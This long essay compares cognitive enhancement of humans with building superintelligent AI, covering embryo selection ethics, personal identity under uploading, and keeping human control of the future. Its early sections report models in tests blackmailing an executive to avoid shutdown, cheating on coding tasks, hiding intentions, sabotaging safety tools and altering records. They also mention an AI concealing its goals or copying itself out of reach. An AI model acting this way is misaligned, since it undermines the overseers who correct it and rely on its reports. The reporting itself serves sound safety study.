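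The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A list of incidents does not show how often models misbehave, but even a rare fault matters in a heavily used system. If a model had an independent 1% chance of cheating on each run, the chance of at least one cheat in a hundred runs would be 63%. People also cheat. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. They estimated that about a fifth lied as much as they could, while 39% were honest.

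### Can developers correct what they find?

Optimists about alignment see such results as faults that engineers can find and fix. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) that people should distinguish problems they can reasonably expect to solve from problems they cannot, and he put unfriendly superintelligence in the first group.

Optimists about machine safety think developers can trace a model's bad behaviour to its source and remove it, which no psychologist could do with a person's cruelty. Anthropic's work on blackmail is a good example. In 2025 the company placed AI models in a fictional office, where they learned that an executive who was about to shut them down was having an affair. Several models often threatened to reveal it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic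 traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. The company says its newer models no longer behave this way.

Developers can also discover how a fault spreads. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic experiment with a model trained on real programming tasks. As the model learned to cheat on the tasks, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

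Both cases support the optimists, because the researchers found a cause and an effective treatment. They also show how hard it is to predict what training will do. Developers may stop a behaviour from appearing in tests without removing the motive for it, especially if a model can tell when it is being tested. New faults also keep appearing. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports progress on blackmail, but also describes agents that altered records, hid a change to a program and tried to steer a human colleague. METR wants companies to investigate the causes of serious incidents, with independent researchers doing the work or at least checking it.

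### Comparing the two routes

Enhanced people have the advantage in the values they start with. Even the worst of them would probably care about some people, and others could draw on centuries of experience with people like them. Developers can aim to give an AI better values than the average person's, and they may succeed, but they have no comparable experience with which to judge whether they have.

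**Speed of change** also favours enhancement. Embryo selection would raise IQ by a few points per generation, giving courts, schools and families time to adapt, while AI companies release new models every few months. But slow change can also hide mistakes. A fault in a new AI model may appear within days, whereas if a genetic method caused a personality disorder that appeared at age 20, parents might already have been using it for two decades.

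At first, **mistakes are easier to correct** in machines than in enhanced people. A company can withdraw a faulty model, retrain it and test thousands of copies before releasing it again. Enhanced people have rights, so nobody could recall them or experiment on them in this way, and they could pass a harmful genetic change on to their children. The machines' advantage lasts only while developers can detect faults and the system cannot prevent repairs. A superintelligence might conceal its goals or copy itself out of reach. Enhanced people would still sleep, grow old and have only one body each, so police could arrest a dangerous one even if they could not outwit that person.

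**Concentration of power** depends on who controls the technology. A few companies build the strongest models, and whoever controls a model controls all its copies. Those copies also share any hidden fault. Enhanced people would come from different families and have different aims, so they could check one another. Benson-Tilsen argues that wide access would make enhancement safer still, because most people disapprove of reckless behaviour and would become better at restraining it. If access stayed narrow, a small group could escape that restraint. He also warns that the first large cohort might form a close community that shared its mistakes, and that the public might trust it too much to object.

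## Is enhancement fair to those it changes and those it leaves behind?

Enhancement could be safe and still be unfair. Parents who select or edit an embryo make a lasting choice for a child who cannot agree to it. Other parents can't afford the procedure or don't want it, and their children may have to compete with enhanced people. The objection that the enhanced child could not consent is weak when the change is small and useful in almost any life, but it gets stronger as the change gets larger. How much other children lose depends mainly on who can pay and on what enhanced people do with their abilities.

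### Can parents choose for a child?

In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas starts from the difference between what grows and what is made. Suppose parents edit an embryo to give their daughter a talent for music. If they had only pushed her to practise, she could argue with them, refuse, or decide at thirty that they had been wrong, but she can't contest a change to her genes in this way. Habermas fears that she would stop seeing herself as the "undivided author" of her life, because her parents' plan would be part of her body. Children normally become their parents' equals by growing up, but she could never change places with her parents and design them.

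Habermas makes an exception for medicine. A doctor who prevents a terrible disease can assume that the child would have agreed, but nobody can assume this about a trait that the parents simply like. He thinks the harm would come from knowing about the plan, since he does not believe that genes determine how a life goes. He admits that people might get used to this knowledge and not mind it.

The philosopher Michael Sandel, a critic of enhancement, replies in *The Case Against Perfection* (2004) that no child chooses its genes, so the alternative to the parents' choice is chance. This is true, but Habermas is worried about the expectations that come with the parents' choice, and there are no such expectations when genes are left to chance.

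*Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) offers a better reply. Parents could choose only traits that help in almost any life, such as a good memory, and so avoid steering the child towards a particular kind of life. Habermas had answered that even a brilliant memory can be a curse to someone who needs to forget. But parents can never be certain that what they do will help. They read bedtime stories because these probably will, although a story could conceivably make a child miserable. The article also finds a tension in Habermas's exception for medicine. If people can feel free only when nobody chose their genes, then correcting a disease gene should damage that feeling too.

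The article does not treat these replies as decisive. Nick Bostrom has suggested that future technology might let people reverse an unwanted change, but a child who hated the change might have to live with it for years before being old enough to decide.

Only part of the objection applies to embryo selection, because parents choose among genomes that arose by chance. But a child could still face their expectations and, because the predictions are weak, might not have the ability they paid thousands of dollars for.

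The philosopher Julian Savulescu takes nearly the opposite view from Habermas. His principle of procreative beneficence (2001) holds that, of the children a couple could have, they should select the one likely to have the best life, and that they should use information about genes that affect intelligence to do so. He thinks others may try to persuade parents but not force them.

Savulescu's principle fits selection better than editing. If the parents had picked another embryo, a different child would have been born, so the selected child can hardly complain of losing a better life. Editing changes a child who would have been born anyway, so a child harmed by the edit has a real grievance. The principle supports selecting for IQ only if intelligence improves lives. The bioethicist Søren Holm doubted that it does, writing that there seemed to be no connection between intelligence and happiness.

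Presumed consent is hardest to defend for strong amplification. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's proposed genomes lie so far outside the natural range that nobody knows what effects they would have. Parents can't reasonably assume that a child would agree to a risk that nobody can know until the first such children exist.

### Taking children as they come

Sandel thinks a lack of consent cannot explain what is wrong with enhancement, since people also feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves. He objects to what he calls the "drive to mastery". Parents do not choose their children as they choose their friends, and he values the humility this teaches, which he calls "openness to the unbidden", a phrase from the theologian William May. Sandel accepts that genetic enhancement resembles the tutoring and tennis camps of ambitious parents, but he concludes that there is something wrong with those practices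 too.

He also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity. People share the cost of illness through insurance partly because they don't know who will fall ill. Similarly, he argues, successful people have reason to help others because their talents are largely luck. If people could choose their talents, the successful might feel they owed others nothing. But an enhanced child would have done nothing to earn parents who could pay, so the child would be as lucky as any natural prodigy.

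Sandel's point about blame is harder to answer. Once a test exists, declining it is also a choice, and others may blame parents for a child's difficulties. His line between healing and mastery is less convincing. He describes how growth hormone, first approved for children with a hormone deficiency, spread to healthy children who were short. Their parents asked why it should matter whether a boy is short because he lacks a hormone or because his parents are short, if other people treat him the same way.

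The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a Vatican document published with Pope Leo XIV's approval, gives a religious version of this objection. The commission regards each person's life and identity as a gift from God. It welcomes medical progress and accepts that people naturally want to surpass themselves. It cites Dante's word "transumanar", meaning to pass beyond the human, but holds that this happens through God's grace and cannot be achieved with technology.

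The commission objects that transhumanists begin by rejecting the human condition, especially the body. It asks whether a demand for ever more perfect people would make some seem superfluous. It also fears that humanity would split into a superior group and a "primitive" one, with no clear account of who would decide which people belonged to each.

A person can want a better memory without despising the one they have, much as people who wear glasses do not reject their eyes. The argument that life is a gift from God will persuade mainly those who already believe it. But people can ask who would decide without holding any religious belief, and the commission is right that few transhumanists have answered that question.

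### Would equal rights survive?

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight thinkers which idea would most threaten humanity's welfare if people embraced it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism and wrote that its first victim might be equality. The Declaration of Independence said in 1776 that all men are created equal, but left out women and black people. Advanced societies slowly came to accept that being human entitles a person to equal rights. Fukuyama thinks this idea of equal rights rests on the belief that everyone shares a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people altered that essence, they might claim greater rights than those left behind.

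Bostrom replied that the idea of a fixed human essence is doubtful, and that a democracy could give equal rights to altered and unaltered people. Rights already do not depend on ability. People with IQs of 75 and 145 each have one vote. The philosopher Allen Buchanan adds that full moral status works like a threshold. Anyone who can reason about how to act has passed it, and reasoning better does not raise their status.

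Fukuyama's example also counts against him. The slaveholders of 1776 shared a human nature with the people they enslaved, and this did not stop them from enslaving them. Equal rights had to be won through political struggle, and the same might be true between enhanced and unenhanced people. The danger is that enhanced people could become much better at politics. A gap of seven IQ points would make little difference, but with a gap of 100 points, unenhanced people might depend on the goodwill of the enhanced.

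### Is the present level of intelligence the best one?

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that many people oppose enhancement simply because it would change things. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the group with the more reliable supply preferred to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable one. In the other group, 58% preferred to keep the supply they had, and under 6% chose the more reliable one.

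The reversal test, which Benson-Tilsen applies to the risk of extinction, is meant to detect this bias. Suppose someone believes that making everybody a little more intelligent would do more harm than good, even if the method were safe. They would almost certainly also oppose making everybody a little less intelligent, for instance by putting lead in the water. If so, they must believe that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it, and they should explain why, since nobody set that level with human welfare in mind.

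Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a trait as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes, buildings and vehicles. Raising intelligence would also require changes, such as rewriting school curricula, but Bostrom and Ord argue that people would make these changes once and benefit permanently.

Their "double reversal test" is meant to take such costs into account:

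1. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage.
2. Scientists offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would accept it.
3. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before.
4. Hardly anyone would add new poison to stop this.

Bostrom and Ord conclude that if people should welcome the higher intelligence at the end of the story, they have a strong reason to welcome the same therapy without the poison.

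The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that critics can answer it in a way they missed. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. The test therefore supports a gain of seven IQ points much better than the gain of 105 that Benson-Tilsen hopes for.

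The reversal test also covers only consequences, so it cannot settle whether parents wrong a child by designing them. Bostrom and Ord allow that Sandel may pass the test, since he wants parents to control their children less than they do now.

### What do the unenhanced lose?

Some advantages are positional, meaning they are valuable only because other people lack them. If a university has 1,000 places and every applicant gains seven IQ points, the same 1,000 people get in. If only rich applicants gain, some of them take places from others. Sandel describes an arms race over height, in which parents spend heavily and no child ends up taller than the rest.

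Other gains are shared. If an enhanced scientist finds a cure for malaria, it will save other people's lives. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan argues that critics wrongly assume one person's gain from enhancement must be another's loss. At first only a few people could read, but literacy became more useful to each reader as others learned, and it made whole societies richer. Cognitive enhancement might do the same. His argument depends on the benefits spreading, and literacy took centuries to reach most people.

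Most real gains are a mixture. A cleverer surgeon may take a job that someone else wanted, but more patients survive.

Few families can afford embryo screening at present prices. Nucleus charges $40,000 for a package that includes IVF, nearly half of what a typical American household earns in a year. Orchid charges $25,000 for ten embryos, before the cost of IVF.

The effect on inequality is still small. The gain of about seven points that Nucleus advertises would move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 68th. The one or two points that might remain after embryo losses are about what an extra year of school adds, and would move the child only to about the 53rd or 55th. The gap could widen if the same families selected embryos in every generation and married one another. At seven points a generation, they would gain about 20 points in three generations, which would take most of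 a century. The price might fall in that time, but IVF needs surgery and skilled staff, so it will not become cheap as easily as software.

Bostrom and Ord apply the reversal test here too. If it would be bad for the rich to become cleverer, would the world be better if they suffered slight brain damage? Few people would say yes. They acknowledge that the test is less useful for people of average means, because raising or lowering their intelligence would make society less equal. They also note that a government can do more than allow or ban a treatment. It could pay for embryo screening, as some governments already pay for IVF. This would help families who want screening but not those who refuse it on principle.

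### From state eugenics to social pressure

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock through breeding. Governments later pursued this by force. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor or disabled, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and then murdered disabled people in large numbers. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society, which directly links the two movements.

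The historian Emily Merchant, quoted in UC Davis's magazine, argues that eugenics also supplied the intellectual foundation for today's research on how genes relate to education and income. An ugly origin is a reason to ask who decides which traits count as better, though it does not make a prediction false.

Defenders of "liberal eugenics", such as Nicholas Agar, say that the crucial difference from earlier eugenics is that the state would stay neutral and let parents follow their own values in deciding what kind of child to have. Sandel answers by comparing two sperm banks. One, which opened in 1980, sought sperm from Nobel Prize winners to improve humanity's "germ plasm". The other, California Cryobank, has no such mission and supplies what its customers want, apparently sperm from tall college graduates with dimples. Sandel thinks anyone troubled by the first should be troubled by the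 second, because both treat children as products of design.

He understates the difference between these businesses and the old laws. The customers of both banks chose to use them, whereas a woman the state sterilised lost any chance of having children.

Still, parents can come under heavy pressure even when no law compels them. Sandel reports that on some sports teams, players who don't take amphetamines face criticism for "playing naked". An insurer might charge more to cover a child whose parents had declined screening, or a government might offer free screening while cutting support for disabled people. Parents could still legally refuse, but many might not be able to afford to. Protecting their choice would require rules for insurers and continued support for disabled children, as well as a ban on coercion.

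### What people say and what they choose

In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,467 Americans, using quotas to match the national population. They asked 735 participants whether they would test embryos for each of four attributes. The other 732 saw information about pairs of embryos and had to choose one from each pair.

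| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of choosing an embryo at above-average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

When asked in general terms, people supported testing for the two medical conditions (67% on average) more than for the two non-medical traits (61%). This preference disappeared when they chose between embryos. The non-medical traits reduced an embryo's chances of being chosen by an average of 34 points, and the medical conditions by about 30. A sample of 623 people in China showed the same pattern.

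The title of the University of Oxford's press release, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, is misleading, because most participants said they would test for low IQ. Edmond Awad, who led the study, describes a kind of deliberate ignorance, in which people are uneasy about asking for such information but use it once they have it. He may be right, but different people answered the questions about testing and about choosing between embryos, so the study does not show that anyone contradicted themselves. Those choosing between embryos also had to pick one and had little other information to base the choice on.

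The choices were hypothetical, and the scenarios presented predictions of behaviour as far more reliable than they are. The wording probably mattered too, because the 61% who were open to non-medical testing had answered questions about avoiding low IQ, whereas the questions in earlier surveys were about selecting for high IQ.

In one such survey, published in *Science*, 43% of the Americans surveyed said they would screen embryos for intelligence, and about a third would edit them to improve a child's chances of university admission, according to Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. Admission depends on how a child compares with other applicants, so if everyone did this, much of the benefit would cancel out. The researchers deliberately set a low bar for their 6,823 participants, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Imagine you could select your future child based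 on likely intelligence*.

Someone may want embryo screening for their own child and still worry about a society in which everybody uses it. EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025), from a think tank that favours regulation, reports that four in five American voters have at least some concerns about the future of embryo screening.

### Which objections apply to superintelligence?

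Habermas's complaint on behalf of a designed child applies to a machine only if the machine has a life of its own to lead. But his concern about irreversible dependence applies to everyone else, because a few developers would make a choice that later generations might be unable to undo, and people could become permanently dependent on something their contemporaries designed.

The drive to mastery that troubles Sandel is at least as strong in an attempt to build a mind to order. The International Theological Commission extends its criticism to artificial general intelligence, warning that knowledge without a body or human relationships threatens people's true good. Inequality would take a different form with superintelligence. It could outthink rich and poor alike, but its owners might gain far more power than any parent could buy for a child. Cures it discovered could still benefit everybody.

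The reversal test gives little support for building superintelligence. People who want AI to become neither more nor less capable need to explain why today's level is best, but they can answer that a much more capable system might escape control. The test is also inconclusive for a change this large.

Consent is a more serious problem for superintelligence than for enhancement. Parents who choose an embryo decide mainly for one child, and other parents can decline to do the same, but nobody could decline to live in a world with a superintelligence. Unlike an embryo, the billions of adults alive today could say whether they want one. Switzerland held national votes in 2015 and 2016 on whether to allow genetic testing of embryos, and about 62% of voters said yes each time. No country has voted on whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

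## Do persons and humanity survive radical enhancement?

An enhancement could be safe, fair and freely chosen and still not benefit the person who chose it, if the person who woke up afterwards was somebody else. Small improvements carry hardly any risk of this, but replacing a brain with a machine carries a serious one, because philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. A similar question applies to humanity, since a species can change so much that its ancestors would not recognise its descendants as their own kind.

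### What makes someone the same person?

Essential properties are the features a thing cannot lose without ceasing to exist. In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) illustrates them with an espresso machine, which is still the same machine after someone turns it off, but not after it melts. If people gave up one of their own essential properties to become more intelligent, the more intelligent person would be someone else. Schneider calls knowingly making such a trade "tantamount to suicide".

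Theories of personal identity differ over which properties a person must keep to survive. According to the psychological theory, which goes back to John Locke, a person survives as long as their memories, plans and character at each stage of life develop from those of the stage before. On this theory, a woman of eighty who has forgotten being six is still the same person, because she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered her childhood. Ray Kurzweil, who holds a version of this view, compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists while the water changes.

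According to biological theories, a person survives as long as the living body, or at least the brain, survives. On this view, a man with advanced dementia is still the same person, however little he remembers, because he is the same organism. Other philosophers think identity is a further fact beyond mind and body, perhaps the presence of a soul. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological view, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view.

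Derek Parfit thought that the question of whether a person survives a radical change often has no deep answer. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) illustrates this with an operation that replaces half a patient's brain with silicon circuits. The patient wants to know whether the person who wakes up will be her, and feels that the answer must be yes or no. For Parfit, this is like asking whether England was the same nation before and after 1066. Once historians know what changed and what stayed the same, they only have to decide how to use the words "same nation".

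Parfit argued that identity is not what matters. Suppose a company destroys a woman's brain while copying her mind onto a computer, and that the psychological theory is right, so she survives. Now suppose the company makes two copies. She can't be both, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be her, so strictly speaking she has ceased to exist. Yet each copy is as good as the single copy was. Parfit asked how "a double success" could be a failure. He concluded that people should care about psychological continuity, whether or not it preserves identity.

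These views give different answers about three kinds of enhancement:

| View | A drug adds 20 IQ points | Chips gradually replace all the neurons | A scan destroys the brain and a computer runs a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Same person | Same person | Same person, if there is only one copy |
| Biological | Same person | Disputed | The person dies |
| Soul or further fact | Probably the same person | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |
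| Parfit's | Almost everything that matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues, even in two copies |

No existing drug adds 20 IQ points, but if one did, hardly anyone would doubt that the patient had survived, since her body and memories would still be in place. Biological theorists could disagree about whether she would survive having chips replace parts of her brain. Those who think a person is a brain would say she dies once too little of it is left, while those who think she is a whole organism might say she lives on with a machine in her head, as a heart patient does with a pacemaker.

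### Chalmers's case for gradual uploading

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines tiny devices that each learn how one neuron behaves and then take its place. If every device copies its neuron perfectly, the patient behaves exactly as before and reports that nothing has changed. The patient's consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between rich experience and none. If it faded, the patient might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds both unlikely and concludes that consciousness would stay.

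He thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. He expects a simulated mind to be a real mind, just as a simulated computer is a real computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

This does not settle whether the patient is the same person, since identical twins could have identical experiences and still be two people. To address that question, Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who has 1% of his brain replaced with artificial parts every month. After one month he is surely still Dave. If each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, then the fully artificial Dave after 100 months is still the original Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing some small part killed him. The process could also run faster, over hours or seconds. Chalmers finds it hard to see where survival would turn into death, so perhaps even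 replacing the whole brain at once would preserve Dave.

Arguments of this form can mislead. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but removing enough grains does. Survival might likewise come in degrees, so that Dave dies gradually without dying in any one month. Chalmers replies that the same worry would then apply to the ordinary replacement of matter in everyone's brain.

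Schneider's main objection is that a pattern can exist in two places at once but a person cannot, so a person must be more than a pattern. Chalmers illustrates the problem with a scan that leaves Dave's brain unharmed. BioDave, the man who had the scan, goes home to his friends and possessions, while DigiDave wakes up in a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Some philosophers answer that a person survives as whatever later being continues them most closely, which would be DigiDave once BioDave was gone. But Dave's survival would then depend on what happened to someone else.

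Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi also reverse Chalmers's argument. If gradual and instant replacement do not differ in principle, and instant replacement only makes a copy, then gradual replacement only makes a copy too. Chalmers can plausibly reply that Dave stays awake during gradual replacement and one stream of consciousness runs from the first month to the last, whereas instant replacement may break that stream. This reply supports gradual uploading but weakens the case for scan-and-copy.

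It also assumes that the chips support consciousness. Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, warns that sophisticated AI may not be conscious, and the same doubt applies to a brain made of chips. If only living tissue can have experiences, Dave would gradually stop having them. Neither he nor his doctors would notice, because the chips would make him say he felt fine. Chalmers admits that there is no "consciousness meter" to settle the matter.

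He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to copy it. In the 2009 survey, 38% of philosophers thought a person would survive teleportation into a body made of new matter, and 31% thought the person would die. When a 2020 survey asked directly about uploading, about 27% answered that the person would survive and about 54% that the person would die.

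Weir thinks transhumanists face a dilemma even if uploading works. They want to become posthuman to escape death and enjoy the result themselves, which assumes that their own survival matters greatly. They rely on the psychological theory to show that they would survive uploading. But if Parfit is right, survival in that sense doesn't matter in itself.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa rejects this step in Parfit's reasoning. He argues that someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a six-sided solid with square faces should start to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir instead compares the case to someone who prizes amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness, and who may reasonably stop prizing it on learning that it is ordinary quartz.

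Weir's dilemma proves less than it seems to, because if Parfit is right, a cancer patient who hopes to be alive next year faces the same problem as someone who hopes to be uploaded. Weir's better point is that continuity matters less as it weakens, so people who care about it have a reason to choose enhancements that change them only slightly.

### Would a posthuman still care about the same things?

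Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement even if the person survives it. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) defines radical enhancement as raising abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Agar accepts more moderate improvements. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he says that readers care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they reveal about human beings, and that people love their families in distinctively human ways. A posthuman might find both trivial. Agar thinks that being a posthuman or a chimpanzee is not objectively inferior, but that his values make it unwise for him to become either.

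Bostrom accepts that becoming better in some ways could be bad for the person who changes. He imagines Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man who admires the composer Joseph Haydn and could turn into him. Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals and personality, so he would gain nothing. But Bostrom argues that people could become posthuman by adding abilities while keeping their old ones. He thinks the case that the person survives is strongest when the changes are slow, when the person freely and competently chooses each step, and when memories, basic desires and close relationships last.

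Bostrom also argues that becoming posthuman could be good by a person's own standards. Most people already want good health, a longer life and a better memory. From what he has seen, gifted people are at least as eager as others to improve their gifts, which suggests that people at the top of the human range would still want to improve. New tastes need not replace old ones, since someone who has learned to enjoy Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. But he allows that some people might have good reason to refuse, such as a man deeply committed to a wife who doesn't want him to become posthuman.

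Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. A child can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, yet nobody thinks children should avoid adulthood. Agar answers that most children want to grow up, and so have reason to respect what their adult selves will think. Adults who don't expect to become posthuman, he argues, can reject the opinion of a future self who would consider their marriage worthless. He also denies that gradual change makes the loss harmless, because dementia is worth preventing even when it comes on slowly.

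The disagreement is hard to settle because, as *Destiny and Desire* points out, radical enhancement would alter the standards people use to judge it. A posthuman's contentment would therefore be weak evidence that the change had been good. Agar's example is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's bodies but keep their memories. The converted can no longer love, yet they sincerely recommend conversion to others.

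A reviewer of Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* is unconvinced, because people who dread what they might become are sometimes wrong about it. Romans may have felt much the same dread about Christians, and American segregationists about the civil rights movement.

Bostrom shows that someone could become posthuman without losing what they love, but not that they would. Enhancement in small steps makes it easier to check for such losses. After a gain of ten IQ points, a woman could see whether she still enjoyed Austen and her husband's company before going further. If she gained hundreds of points overnight, she could check only after the whole change, when she might no longer care about the answer.

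### Descent and displacement

A species can disappear because its members die without descendants, often when another species displaces them. It can also disappear through pseudoextinction, in which its descendants change so much that biologists give them a new name. The Neanderthals were mostly displaced, although many people alive today carry a little of their DNA.

It is hard to say when our descendants would no longer be human. Opponents of transhumanism sometimes appeal to a duty to preserve human nature, but Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, asks how anyone can know what the human essence is. Agar avoids this question by defining a species as a group whose members are normally able and willing to reproduce with one another. Bronstein, in a *Book review* (2010) of Agar's *Humanity's End*, objects that this definition may become obsolete if most reproduction happens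 in a laboratory dish, and prefers to define a species as a group engaged in a common act of social reproduction. By this standard, posthumans who raised their children among unenhanced people and taught them the same stories could still belong to our species.

Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes reaching posthuman abilities through moderate enhancements alone. Each generation would make a modest change, assess the results and vote on whether to continue. To spare adults a sudden transformation, parents would have to give children some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, before their values had settled. If each generation gained seven IQ points, the average would rise by 105 points in 15 generations, or about four centuries, and nobody alive at any stage would feel that their own kind had ended.

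Small losses can still add up. If a society keeps the same share of its original values at every step, then:

**share remaining = (share kept at each step)^(number of steps)**

If people kept 99.9% of their values at each of a thousand steps, 37% would remain at the end. If they kept 99% at each step, almost none would. Values are hard to count, and later generations could recover some that earlier ones lost, but the calculation shows how a large change can happen in steps that each look negligible to the people who approve them.

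Voting at every step would not reliably prevent this, because the voters change too. Suppose each improvement in concentration slightly weakened parents' attachment to their children. The first generation might accept a tiny loss for a large benefit. The next would care a little less about children and so accept a further loss more easily. After a thousand votes, parents might hardly notice whether their children were at home, and nobody would object. The first generation would have voted against this outcome if anyone had offered it all at once.

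Even if people endorse every step, a thousand steps can therefore produce beings that those who approved the first step would call replacements. This alone does not make the change bad. A medieval bishop might have said the same of modern Europeans, who have given up some of his values for good reasons. But modern Europeans can still read the bishop's arguments and explain why they disagree. If posthumans could no longer understand why humans had loved their children, the change would be much closer to replacement, even if posthumans descended from humans in an unbroken line.

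Brennan accepts that humanity would lose something. He imagines that *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, gave way to ours only 300 to 500 years ago. He thinks people would be more curious about it than they are now, but would still look to *Homo sapiens* for their own cultural and philosophical history. Posthumans might likewise be curious about Shakespeare without seeing him as part of their own history. Brennan argues that this loss could come with progress, and that each generation could stop enhancing if life was getting worse.

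### Is a chosen transformation still extinction?

Émile Torres thinks the distinction between descent and displacement obscures how much the two have in common. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that many technologists who would hate to see unrelated machines replace humanity still want people to merge with machines or upload themselves. Mainstream transhumanism would then also end with our species being replaced, by transformed versions of ourselves. Torres accepts that posthumans and ordinary people could in theory live side by side, but considers this totally implausible because ordinary people would be no use to posthumans and would take up resources that posthumans wanted.

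Defenders of enhancement can reply that a transformation is not extinction if the people transformed have chosen it. Extinction is terrible mainly because people die and lose the future they hoped for. If everyone slowly became posthuman by choice, *Homo sapiens* might cease to exist without anyone dying as a result. Bostrom's condition that people freely choose each step and Brennan's repeated votes both help ensure that the transformation is chosen.

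The reply applies only to people who agree. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres says that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want digital posthumans to take over. This is an exaggeration, since some technologists do want that, but few people have had any say. Parents may be willing to screen an embryo for low IQ without agreeing that their descendants should be software.

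Brennan considers groups that might refuse every enhancement, like the Amish with modern technology. He thinks it would be unreasonable to require everyone's consent, because nobody held a global vote on the internet or mobile phones. But people who refuse enhancement could live among neighbours with an advantage of 100 IQ points, a far greater disadvantage than not having a phone. Bronstein adds that many of the world's poor would have no access to enhancement, so they would be left behind without having refused it.

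Torres's prediction may not come true. Societies already support people who produce nothing, and posthumans might protect their unenhanced relatives through laws and property rights. This would be most likely if enhancement spread slowly and most families took part, because nearly everyone would then have both enhanced and unenhanced relatives. It would be much less likely if a small group uploaded themselves, ran at many times human speed and wanted the land and electricity that everyone else was using.

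### How the methods compare

Different methods preserve different kinds of continuity:

| Method | The same persons | The biological lineage | Culture and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and modest brain implants | Continue | Continues | Continue |
| Embryo selection for a few IQ points | Live and die as before | Continues | Continue |
| Strong genetic amplification | Live and die as before | Continues, perhaps as a new species | Uncertain |
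| Radical enhancement of adults through implants | Probably continue if change is gradual | Continues while they have biological children | Uncertain |
| Gradual replacement of the brain | Continue on the psychological view; disputed on others | Ends if everyone does it and nobody has biological children | Probably continue at first, then uncertain |
| Scan-and-copy uploading | Disputed | Ends on the same condition | Continue at first if the copy is faithful, then uncertain |

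Uploading might save people who are already alive, which genetic methods cannot do, but it could end the human lineage that genetic methods protect. Whether culture and values last depends more on how large and fast the changes are than on the method. A family that gained seven IQ points in a generation could still discuss Austen together, but an upload running far faster than its relatives could hardly hold a conversation with them.

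## Could people still steer their future beside a benevolent superintelligence?

If developers built a benevolent superintelligence that cured most diseases, the same people would live on, with their families and cultures intact. But they could still lose the fourth kind of continuity, human control of the future. They might give the machine the final say, or institutions might slowly stop depending on them. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to prevent either outcome once a superintelligence exists.

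### Delegation and handover

A town council that lets an AI run its traffic lights has delegated a task. The council still sets the goals, such as fewer accidents and shorter queues. It can check the accident figures and go back to the old signal timers if it dislikes the results. In a handover, humanity would survive but give AI the final say over the direction of civilisation. For the town, this would mean that the AI decided what mattered most and the council could not overrule it.

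The difference depends on whether people can take a decision back, not on how much work the machine does. Airline passengers do nothing to fly the plane, but they choose where to go. People can lose the ability to take decisions back without ever choosing to give it up. If the engineers who understood the old traffic-light timers retire, and the town builds new junctions that work only under AI control, the council keeps its legal right to switch the system off but can no longer do so safely.

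People already delegate many small decisions to AI, and the dispute is about who has final authority. In *Being Against Handoverism*, for example, Mowshowitz (2026) says his own coding agent makes decisions for him while it works.

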